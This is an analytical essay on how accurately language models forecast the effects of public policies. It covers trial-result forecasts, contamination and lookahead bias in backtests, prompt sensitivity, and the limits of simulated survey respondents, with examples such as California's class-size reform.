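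*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no better, and often worse, than those of simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect".

Averaging forecasts makes them much more accurate. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict how hard people would work under different incentives in an online experiment with nearly 10,000 participants. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, they report a correlation of 0.77 between the average forecast and the results across 15 treatments, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still be too large, so an official should still shrink the average. The platform also recommends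 both averaging and shrinking.

Vivalt's test doesn't show whether the models forecast better than people, because no human forecasters answered its questions. The models clearly beat the rule of always predicting "no effect", which the scientists in Bowen's test could not beat. But that doesn't show the models are better than those scientists, because the two tests used different studies and the rule does badly wherever effects are large.

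Vivalt also compared the models with another common source of advice, earlier studies of the same policy. For each policy and outcome in an older collection of evaluations, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, she predicted the result of each study from the others. The mean squared error was 0.095, against 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, partly because the older studies had larger effects, which are harder to predict to within a given distance. After she rescaled those effects to match the recent papers used to test the models, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from GPT-6 Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). A city that has five earlier trials of similar training programmes should use them, ideally by including them in the description it gives the model.

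### Predicting events and predicting effects

Language models have a longer record of predicting events than of predicting trial results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

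Language models probably matched superforecasters a little sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models, which is help that Vivalt did not give her models. It ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

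The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that forecasters see the current market price when they answer a market question, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August reliably beat that price. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard. These objections weaken the claim that machines are ahead, but "likely parity" remains a fair description of the ForecastBench results.

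Skill of this kind does not necessarily carry over to predicting the effects of policies. Suppose unemployment varies between cities with an SD of 2 percentage points, and a training programme lowers it by 0.3 points. A forecaster who predicts every city's rate perfectly, except for assuming that the programme does nothing, will be wrong by 0.3 points in the cities that adopt it. Even if every city adopted it, the forecaster would still account for about 98% of the variation between cities, despite knowing nothing about the programme's effect, which is what a mayor wants to know. Local trends and last year's figures help predict the level of unemployment, but they largely cancel out when one subtracts the outcome without the programme from the outcome with it. There is also usually no market price for the effect of a policy.

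A little direct evidence suggests that some of the skill of forecasting events carries over to predicting trial results. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes a study by David Rhys Bernard in which people with experience of forecasting events predicted the effects found in trials. They were more accurate than members of the public on every measure, but more accurate than academics on only some.

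Vivalt's test avoids much of this problem because the models had to forecast effects, and most of those effects came from randomised trials. In a study without random assignment, a model could score well by anticipating the study's bias. For example, a model asked to forecast LaLonde's survey comparisons would have been marked correct for predicting that training lowers men's earnings.

### Which policies resemble the studies?

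Of the 39 candidate papers, 37 used some form of random assignment. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopt a policy with the change in places that don't. These two papers study something closer to a legislature's decisions than most of the others do, but their reported effects are also the most open to bias.

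Many of the other papers tested something that researchers could give to one person and withhold from another, such as information in a survey, an AI tutor or help with job applications. One exception was a nationwide scheme that rewarded households for using less electricity at peak times, but it supplied only one question. The nursing-home audit supplied 275, and it measured discrimination rather than the effect of a policy. Vivalt's average error is therefore a better guide to how well a model will forecast the effect of a reminder letter than the effect of a new pension system.

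The study descriptions were also unusually detailed, since Vivalt chose registrations that could support numerical questions. Models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately. She suggests that fuller descriptions could improve forecasts, but notes that these studies may simply be easier to predict. An official would come closest to repeating her test by giving the model a document of several pages that says who is eligible, what they will receive, how many people will take part, which outcome matters and when it will be measured, rather than just asking "Would job training raise earnings?"

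A few papers produced much of the error. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which paper is left out. Judging from the lower figure, the model's typical error on the paper it predicted worst was about 0.3 SD, or $4,500 a year in the training example. An official can't know in advance whether the forecast for her policy will be this far off, although a wide interval would be a warning.

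Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and every model still did better than the average of the remaining papers. The good results therefore do not depend on a few lucky papers. The models could also forecast large effects. Four papers released in January 2026 had effects that were typically about 0.6 SD, and her figures imply that GPT-5.5's typical error on them was under 0.2 SD. A model that had only learned to forecast effects close to zero would have missed these almost entirely.

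Still, only about a tenth of the questions the models wrote were scored, mostly because the papers did not report a matching result. If researchers tend to leave out results that surprised or disappointed them, the models' true error is larger than 0.021. Accuracy may also depend on whether the outcome is an attitude or a behaviour. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) notes that most evidence on how well language models recover experimental effects comes from online experiments with written treatments, or from correlations pooled over many studies. Vivalt's papers include more field experiments, but she doesn't report accuracy separately for attitudes and behaviour.

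### From Tennessee's classrooms to California's

Even a perfect forecast of a trial may be a poor forecast of the same policy across a whole state. Tennessee began the best-known experiment on class size in 1985. According to Rockoff, it involved 79 schools, 328 classes and about 6,500 pupils, and randomly assigned pupils and teachers to classes that averaged 15 or 23 pupils. Pupils in the small classes learned more. Chingos (2012) writes in *Class Size and Student Outcomes* that state laws on class size became especially popular afterwards, and counts at least 24 states that required or rewarded smaller classes in recent decades.

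California acted in 1996, cutting classes from about 30 pupils to 20 between kindergarten and third grade. Educators and policymakers expected large gains, as Jepsen and Rivkin (2002), in *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement*, report. The programme cost about $1 billion in its first year and $1.6 billion a year by 2002, according to Hayward and Kirst (2002), in *What have we learned about class size reduction in California?*

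Tennessee's trial of small classes, in 79 schools, needed so few extra teachers that it hardly affected who was available to teach. California created 25,000 teaching posts in two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had never taught or were not fully certified, and some experienced teachers left poor districts for new posts in richer ones. The Tennessee trial was designed to keep teacher quality the same in small and large classes, so its result could not include the effect of a change in teacher quality.

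Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated both sides of the change. They compared grades within the same school as class sizes and teachers changed from year to year. Having ten fewer pupils in a class raised scores by about 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher, compared with one who had at least two years' experience, lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07. (Their SD describes the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of pupils' scores, so these figures aren't comparable with Vivalt's.) For mathematics, the net effect is roughly

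gain = 0.10 − 0.10 × (rise in the share of first-year teachers).

A child who moved into a smaller class but got a new teacher in place of an experienced one gained almost nothing. In a school where the share of first-year teachers rose by 30 percentage points, the average gain fell to 0.07 SD. Across the state, first-year teachers made up 12.3% of all teachers in the 1997–98 school year and 6.3% four years later. If the later share was normal, the extra new teachers reduced the average pupil's gain by about 0.006 SD, a small part of the benefit.

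The trial's result was therefore most misleading about the schools that had the most trouble hiring. An earlier paper, Jepsen and Rivkin's *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that falling teacher quality partly or, in some cases, fully cancelled the benefit of smaller classes in schools with mostly Black pupils. The true loss may have been larger than the later estimates imply, because experience and certification explain only a small part of the difference between good and bad teachers.

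The programme's size also made its effects harder to measure. California had no statewide test results from before the reform, and over 90% of schools had cut their first- and second-grade classes by 1998, so few schools remained for comparison. RAND's *Class Size Reduction in California* (2000) found a small gain in third grade. Some evaluators compared pupils in the smaller classes with older pupils, whose classes had not shrunk. But if good teachers left fifth grade to take the new small classes, fifth-graders' scores would have fallen, making the reform look better than it was.

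Even if a language model had forecast Tennessee's result to the second decimal place, California's officials would still have needed separate forecasts of how many qualified teachers they could hire and how much inexperienced teachers would lower scores. The city with the training programme has a similar problem. A trial with 200 trainees leaves the local job market almost unchanged, but if the city trains 20,000 people, some of them will compete with one another and with other residents for the same jobs.

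An official can describe the full programme to a language model and ask it to allow for such effects. Models' training data covers California's teachers, so they may well mention the problem without being asked. But Vivalt's error of 0.053 SD does not apply to the answer, since almost none of the papers in her test evaluated a policy on that scale. Researchers could extend her test with trials that randomly assign whole towns or school districts, whose results include at least the local effects on hiring and wages.

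The share of first-year teachers in California was close to its old level within a few years of the reform, though the share without full certificates stayed high. A forecast based on the trial would therefore have needed a larger correction for the first year of the reform than for the fifth.

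## Language models tested on past policies

Vivalt tested each model only on results released after its knowledge cutoff, which left her at most 36 papers. A researcher could backtest a model in an afternoon on the thousands of older policy evaluations in journals, but the model's training data may include their results. This problem, called contamination, can make a model appear to forecast well when it is only recalling published results.

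Suppose a researcher asks a model about the results of 100 past policies. The model's training data includes the results for 60 of them. It recalls all 60 and gets half of the other 40 right. It scores 80%, but it would score 50% on new policies, which are the ones officials have to decide about. Nobody can work out the 50% from the 80% without knowing how many of the results were in the training data.

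When researchers test a language model on a past policy, they often tell it to imagine an earlier date and ignore everything it has learned about later events. If later information affects the forecast anyway, the forecast has lookahead bias. Economists can avoid most of this problem with conventional economic models by re-estimating them using only data up to the chosen date. Retraining a large language model for every date would cost far too much.

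### Inflation forecasts in hindsight and in real time

Backtests have produced some impressive results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) used Google's PaLM to retrospectively forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of a leading survey of professional forecasters in most years and at almost every horizon.

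In *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether results like this hold up when the outcomes are not yet known. From May 2024 to June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later sent almost the same request with "current" dates from January 2019 to April 2024, and told the model to use only information available at the time. They compared the forecasts with the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, a published estimate of the current month's inflation.

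The table shows how both did on the current month. Typical errors are root mean squares, in percentage points.

| Months forecast | GPT-4 Turbo, typical error | Cleveland Fed, typical error | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, in hindsight | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, in hindsight but after the assumed cutoff | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
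| May 2024 to June 2025, in real time | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in real time, but only because inflation had become steadier and easier to forecast. Its mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's before the cutoff, 12.8 times after it and 7.3 times in real time. In real time, it did no better than chance at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall, and its forecasts for the coming year hardly changed from one month to the next.

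Knowledge of the actual outcomes probably helped the model forecast dates before the cutoff. In one set of hindsight forecasts, Alam and colleagues set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation in May 2022. Actual inflation that month was 8.53%, and 17.5% of the model's answers were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, so a forecaster in May 2021 had little reason to choose 8.6%.

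Leaked answers explain only part of the later decline. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and the request included no recent inflation figures, so by 2025 the model lacked data that any human forecaster would have had. Adding search results made its forecasts move more but did not reliably make them more accurate. Policymakers can therefore infer little from the study about how well a 2026 model with current data would forecast inflation, though it is good evidence that a backtest can make a model look much better than it is.

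Testing only on events after the cutoff is safer, provided the cutoff is right. Alam and colleagues used April 2023, the date OpenAI gave when it announced the model, but OpenAI's documentation lists December 2023.

### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

High accuracy in a backtest does not prove that answers leaked, because a good forecaster would also be accurate. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) looked for signs of later information in a model's errors. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how fast the US economy had grown in a given quarter and told it to use no later information. They then compared its error with the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus the growth professional forecasters had expected. Nobody in the earlier quarter could have known that surprise, so the two should be unrelated.

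In data since 1990, excluding 2020, the model's estimate of growth in the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher for each point of surprise growth in the next quarter. The model seems to have mixed together data from neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the relation appeared only after they adjusted for recent growth and forecasters' expectations.

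In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used a simpler check that needs no professional forecasts. They gave a model three figures for the US economy: the central bank's interest rate, growth and inflation. One version of the prompt gave the figures their real date, such as May 2005, while the other dated the same figures February 2030. Both versions told the model to ignore everything after May 2002 except the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction should give the same forecasts in both cases.

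They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008 the figures were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than they did with a 2030 date. DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained its pessimism without mentioning any event from 2008, so its explanation alone would not have revealed the leak.

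A different forecast for 2030 could also mean that the model reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for various future dates. In most cases, these differed from one another much less than the forecasts for real and fake dates did. Passing the test would not prove that a model has no lookahead bias.

Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could do better on the past than on the present. Its training data contain detailed accounts of what officials, banks and newspapers were saying in early 2008, which a forecaster could have known at the time, but nothing comparable about last month. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. An official can reduce it by giving the model recent reports and data, though the model will still have less information than it had for 2008.

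### Forty policies and five ways of asking

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the effects of real policies, including minimum wages, class sizes and gun laws. The study covered 40 cases with published evaluations, used five prompts for each, and repeated every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 trials. Overall, GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

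Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. The models got 98.7% of these right, but the correct answer was "no" every time, so a program that always printed "no" would have scored 100%.

The other 26 cases are more informative, because the model had to predict whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or shown no significant change if the government had not adopted the policy. Accuracy on these cases depended heavily on the prompt.

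| Prompt | Accuracy on three-way questions |
|---|---|
| The plain question | 72% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician", then the question | 53.3% |
| The question, with instructions to think step by step | 93.1% |
| The question, with a template for listing causes and confounding factors | 94% |
| The question, after a statement that some analysts think the policy had no meaningful effect | 34.2% |

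The two low scores partly reflect how He built the test. Each question had three possible answers, and "no significant change" was never the correct one, so any prompt that made a model more cautious was bound to lower its score. About two thirds of the errors with the econometrician prompt were "no significant change" answers. Many real policies have little effect, and the cautious prompts would have done better in a test that included more of them.

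The wording of the question may have caused other errors. In one case, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The correct answer in the key is that lateness would "decrease" without the fines, meaning it would have been lower than with them. But without the fines, lateness would probably have stayed at its earlier level, so a model could reasonably answer "no significant change". Only 39% of answers to this question were correct.

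His own explanation is that models struggle with counter-intuitive results. Thinking step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on cases he classed as obvious and by 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. But across all prompts, the models were about equally accurate on the two groups (68.2% and 69%). It is also unclear which cases belong in which group. He classified them himself, and when three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each got 63% to 65% of the 40 cases right.

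The largest weakness is contamination, because He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data. The models did no better on studies with more citations, which He takes as a sign that they were not simply looking up the answers. This is weak evidence, because there were only 40 cases and nearly all were well known. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how well these models would forecast a new policy.

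These tests do show how much a model's answer can depend on how the question is asked. Suppose a minister wants to close a youth programme, and her adviser asks a chatbot what would happen without it, adding that some analysts think it makes no difference. In He's test, a sentence like that cut accuracy from 72% to 34.2%, even though the models had probably read the answers. The sentence might have even more influence when the policy is new and there is no published result to recall.

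The minister may believe she has independent support for her view. Asking again would do little to correct the mistake, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Taking the most common of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. It would be more useful to ask the question neutrally, then with a sentence favouring the programme, then with one against it. If the forecast changes to match the added sentence, the minister has learned almost nothing about the programme.

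Some models are much harder to sway. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.3% on the three-way questions across all five prompts, so it must have scored at least 71% with the sceptical one, even if it answered every question correctly with the other four. The other three models must then have averaged 22% or less with the sceptical prompt, below the 33% expected from guessing. Officials should therefore test the model they use.

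### Rule changes on a Chinese social network

A backtest is more convincing if the answers were never widely published. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected three years of posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network whose users can submit notes correcting misleading posts. Weibo changed the rules for these notes five times between November 2023 and October 2025. In May 2025, for example, it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes.

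For each change, Fan and colleagues gave forecasters the new policy and data from before it took effect. They asked whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted each day, would rise, fall or stay about the same in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90. There were 40 questions in all. To determine the correct answers, they compared actual activity with a projection of the earlier trend, and counted differences of up to 20% as "about the same". If the projection was 100 notes a day and users submitted 130, the answer was "increase".

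GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right. Three other models got between 39.2% and 53.3%, and 12 human forecasters averaged 50%. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can beat people at predicting what follows a rule change, but the margin is uncertain. If the 40 questions were independent, GPT-6 Astra's score would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. But they concern only five events, and one event can move all four measures together, so the true uncertainty is larger. The human forecasters' 50% is an average of individual scores, and combining their answers might have produced a better forecast, as it did when academics predicted the results of experiments.

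Contamination is less likely here than in He's test but still possible, because GPT-6 Astra's training data extend to April 2026, after the last outcome in the test. The test's answers also don't isolate the policies' effects, since a major news story in the same week as a rule change could also have raised activity. Fan and colleagues say their data cannot establish what the changes caused.

The direction was also much easier to predict than the timing. Fan and colleagues used language models to set the parameters of an agent-based model of Weibo's users, which then forecast daily activity. The forecasts' average correlation with actual activity was between −0.10 and 0.16, depending on the language model and the measure. A manager deciding whether to hire more reviewers could make some use of GPT-6 Astra's predictions of direction, but the simulation would not help her plan their shifts.

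### Larger benchmarks and simple rules

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used many more studies, testing GPT-4o on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics journals. For each conclusion, the model had to choose among the real finding, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. When the researchers repeated each question 20 times, the model was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%, so, as in He's test, consistent answers were not always correct.

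Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had already seen the results in training by looking at papers published in 2024, after its October 2023 cutoff. Accuracy was higher for those papers than for papers from any other year. This is mildly reassuring, but economists usually circulate drafts for years before publication, so the model may have read many of the results. Vivalt's test is stronger because she searched for such early disclosures and scored the size of each effect as well as its direction.

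*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill by describing real policies to models and asking how a researcher should estimate their effects. Its main results use 74 papers from 2025, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. GPT-5.1, which had the highest overall score among models without extra tools, chose the same statistical method as the original study 49.3% of the time. Always answering "difference-in-differences" would have matched 42 of the 74 studies, or 57%. Several methods can suit the same policy, so a different choice is not always a mistake, but the result gives officials little reason to let a model design an evaluation unsupervised.

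A simple rule also did well in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which had models predict whether each of 99 bills about AI would pass. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bills that passed and the accuracy on bills that failed. A model that read only the text of each bill scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, because federal bills pass much less often than others. Adding earlier events to the text raised the model's score to 0.89.

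Le and colleagues' highest score was 0.96, from a system that combined several simulated participants. But 64% of the bills predated the training of the models it used, and the researchers say their results on passage are not a fully controlled test of forecasting. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a system to a legislature as 96% accurate, so the legislature should ask how many of the bills came after the training data ended and how well a one-line rule would have done.

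### Forecasts for a president who lost

Some policy forecasts remain hard to test even when the model cannot have read the outcome. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Max Ghenis, who runs a nonprofit that makes policy simulation software, asked models to forecast 2025 if Kamala Harris won the 2024 US election and if Donald Trump won. Each model wrote a scene set in January 2026 in which an economist reviews the past year's data, and Ghenis took the figure at the end as its forecast. He ran 500 trials for each model and measure.

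GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok all forecast better outcomes under Harris than under Trump, but by different amounts. GPT-4o forecast that economic output per person would be $388 higher under Harris, and Grok forecast that it would be $802 higher. Their figures for the fall in the poverty rate were 1.76 and 3.42 percentage points, respectively. Claude and Gemini refused to answer.

Trump won, so only the forecasts for his presidency can be compared with events. Even an exact match would not show whether the model was right about which president would have been better for the economy. The forecasts are also conditional on each candidate winning, so part of the difference between them may reflect the circumstances in which each would win rather than what they would do in office.

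Ghenis knew of no backtests of forecasts like these. Each presidential election has only one winner, so scoring forecasts for more of them would still not show what would have happened under the losing candidates. Researchers could come nearer to testing this with hundreds of very close elections for mayor or governor. Chance largely decides which party wins such a race, so places where a party barely won can stand in for places where it barely lost. If the elections took place after the model's cutoff, researchers could check its forecasts of the difference between the parties against results that were not in its training data.

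Without such a test, the models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they are likely to share errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, and two of these three came from the same company. Suppose each model's forecast of the difference in output is typically off by $1,000. If their errors were independent, the average of the three would typically be off by about $580. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be off by about $930, so the second and third models would add very little accuracy. Microsimulation would provide a better check because its errors have different causes, and Ghenis is interested in combining it with language models.

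## Simulated citizens and simulated societies

Officials can also have a language model answer as one citizen at a time and work out a policy's effect from the answers. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built a modest version of this, called Echo, for testing public announcements. Its *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes how the tool works. An official pastes in a draft, and several simulated respondents, language models playing people with given characteristics, write how they might react. GovTech bases the respondents on transcripts of real focus groups, so that their objections come from things Singaporeans have said.

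As an example of what can go wrong, the agency cites a British poster from January 2021 urging people to stay at home. It showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and the government withdrew it within days. A focus group might have caught the problem, but organising one and analysing the results can take months.

GovTech tried Echo on a sample budget announcement that added $2 billion over three years to a scheme for sharing the cost of pay rises for lower-wage workers. A simulated small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulation and the effect on staffing. A simulated "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years ended. Clearer wording might deal with the owner's complaint about cost, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself.

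The agency calls such output "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants to use it to improve focus groups without running fewer of them. The simulated respondents don't need to be very accurate to help with this, because an official can dismiss a silly objection in seconds. GovTech could still test whether Echo is worth using by asking a colleague to list likely objections too, then counting how many of the focus group's actual complaints appeared on each list.

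Estimating an effect requires much more accuracy. A researcher might take 1,000 profiles from a survey and have the model answer as each person twice, once after reading about a policy and once without. If average support is 58 out of 100 with the text and 52 without it, the estimated effect is 6 points. Unlike a real person, a simulated respondent can supply both Y(1) and Y(0). But both come from the model, so the estimate is useful only if the text changes the model's answers as it would change real people's.

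### Good rankings and bad budgets

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published the strongest evidence for the method in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 answer as hypothetical Americans who had seen the experimental messages. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation also stayed high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model was not simply recalling results.

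The effect sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

This matters for a budget. Suppose a ministry is considering three ways to tell people about a benefit they haven't claimed, and a simulation predicts twice the true effect for each.

| Method | Cost per person | Rise in claims, forecast | Rise in claims, actual | Cost per extra claim, forecast | Cost per extra claim, actual |
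|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | $20 | 8 points | 4 points | $250 | $500 |
| Letter with a form | $9 | 6 points | 3 points | $150 | $300 |
| Text message | $1 | 1 point | 0.5 points | $100 | $200 |

The forecasts rank the methods correctly, and their correlation with the actual effects is exactly 1. But if the ministry is willing to pay up to $280 for an extra claim, the forecasts support all three methods even though only the text message is worth the money. A trial of the phone calls sized from the forecast would also include too few people, because detecting a rise of 4 points takes about four times as many people as detecting one of 8.

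The ministry could sensibly halve forecasts for US survey experiments simulated with GPT-4, where researchers have measured the exaggeration. The right correction could be quite different for another model or for an outcome such as benefit claims.

Ranking is also harder when the options are alike. Ashokkumar's team looked at 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that the effects within a megastudy are closer together. If a forecaster's errors have an SD of 1 point, the forecasts will correlate at about 0.89 with true effects that have an SD of 2 points, but at only 0.45 if the true effects have an SD of 0.5 points. An official choosing between five drafts of the same letter should therefore expect less help from forecasts than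 one choosing between a letter, a phone call and a cash payment.

Simulated respondents may also be a poor guide to how an effect varies. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Bickley adds that the *Nature* study found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reports that language models typically forecast opinion best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries.

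### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Before trusting simulated respondents, a careful official would probably check that they answer surveys as real people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulated respondents that pass this check also give accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention described the scientific consensus, and another asked people to write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, through a task that could lead to up to eight trees being planted. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

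Three language models received each participant's profile, including age, country, education, politics and household appliances, along with the text of the intervention. Their answers differed from the participants' real answers by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, about the same as two ordinary regressions (23.0 and 23.7 points). But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

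A model that predicts levels of support more accurately can still be worse at estimating the effect of a message. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it. A model that predicts 50 and 52 is wrong by 10 points each time but gets the 2-point effect right. Another model that predicts 57 and 65 looks far more realistic because it is wrong by only 3 points each time, but its estimated effect of 8 points is four times the true effect.

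The comparison with regressions is somewhat unfair to the language models, since the regressions learned from real participants' responses, which a government doesn't have before running an experiment. But chance may hide part of the gap between the two methods. Each intervention reached only about 80 people per country on average, so if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effects by nearly 4 points. Much of the regressions' error could therefore be noise in the experiment, in which case the language models' true error is more than twice the regressions'.

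Li and Ji then chose a prompt by how well it reproduced real answers, as a government probably would. They compared several prompts using only people who had received no intervention, and the most realistic one showed the model the answers of six similar participants. When they applied this prompt to the whole experiment, the error in estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, Claude 3 Haiku's error increased from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the six participants had received the same intervention as the person the model was simulating.

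A different prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It lowered the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to 5.4 to 5.8 points overall, not far above the regressions' error. However, checking for realism did not consistently identify this prompt as a good one.

Errors were largest for action. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was barely related to action, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was 0.39 among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The models seem to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs about the climate. An official might get a usable estimate of how an advertisement changes support for recycling but a very poor estimate of how much more people recycle.

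They also reversed the persuasive content of three interventions. GPT-4o-mini's estimated effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but its estimated effects on action did not change consistently. An official can run the same check by rewriting an announcement so that it argues against the policy. If the simulated effect hardly changes, the model isn't responding to the argument. Passing the check doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, as Li and Ji point out, because a model can react in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

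The same weak relation between realism and accuracy appeared in two further experiments with 20,785 participants. But all three experiments were about climate change, and the models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and already old by 2026.

### Stronger models and missing variety

Tests on stronger models give little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3.6, act as participants in 15 published experiments. The models got the direction of 78.6% to 83.3% of 42 effects right, but the three larger ones missed the size of effects by an average of 1.25 to 3.9 SD. Qwen3.6 missed by an average of 0.80 SD, which is conventionally the size of a large effect.

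Most of this error probably comes from too little variety among the simulated people. If real participants' average rating on a seven-point scale rises from 4.2 to 4.6, and ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.6, the effect is 0.25 SD. A model may predict both averages perfectly and still give answers with an SD of only 0.2. Dividing the same 0.4 points by 0.2 gives an effect of 2 SD, eight times too large. In one of the experiments, the three larger models produced no variation within a pair of conditions. Ye, Huo and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which also makes their answers more alike.

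An official can avoid this mistake by asking for the effect in points, or by dividing the simulated difference by the standard deviation from a survey of real people. Neither step would have corrected the errors in the climate experiment, which Li and Ji had already measured in points.

Other studies have found the same lack of variety. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *BehaviorBench*. General-purpose models predicted population averages better than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about GPT-5.4 and recommends using simulated samples "only with great caution".

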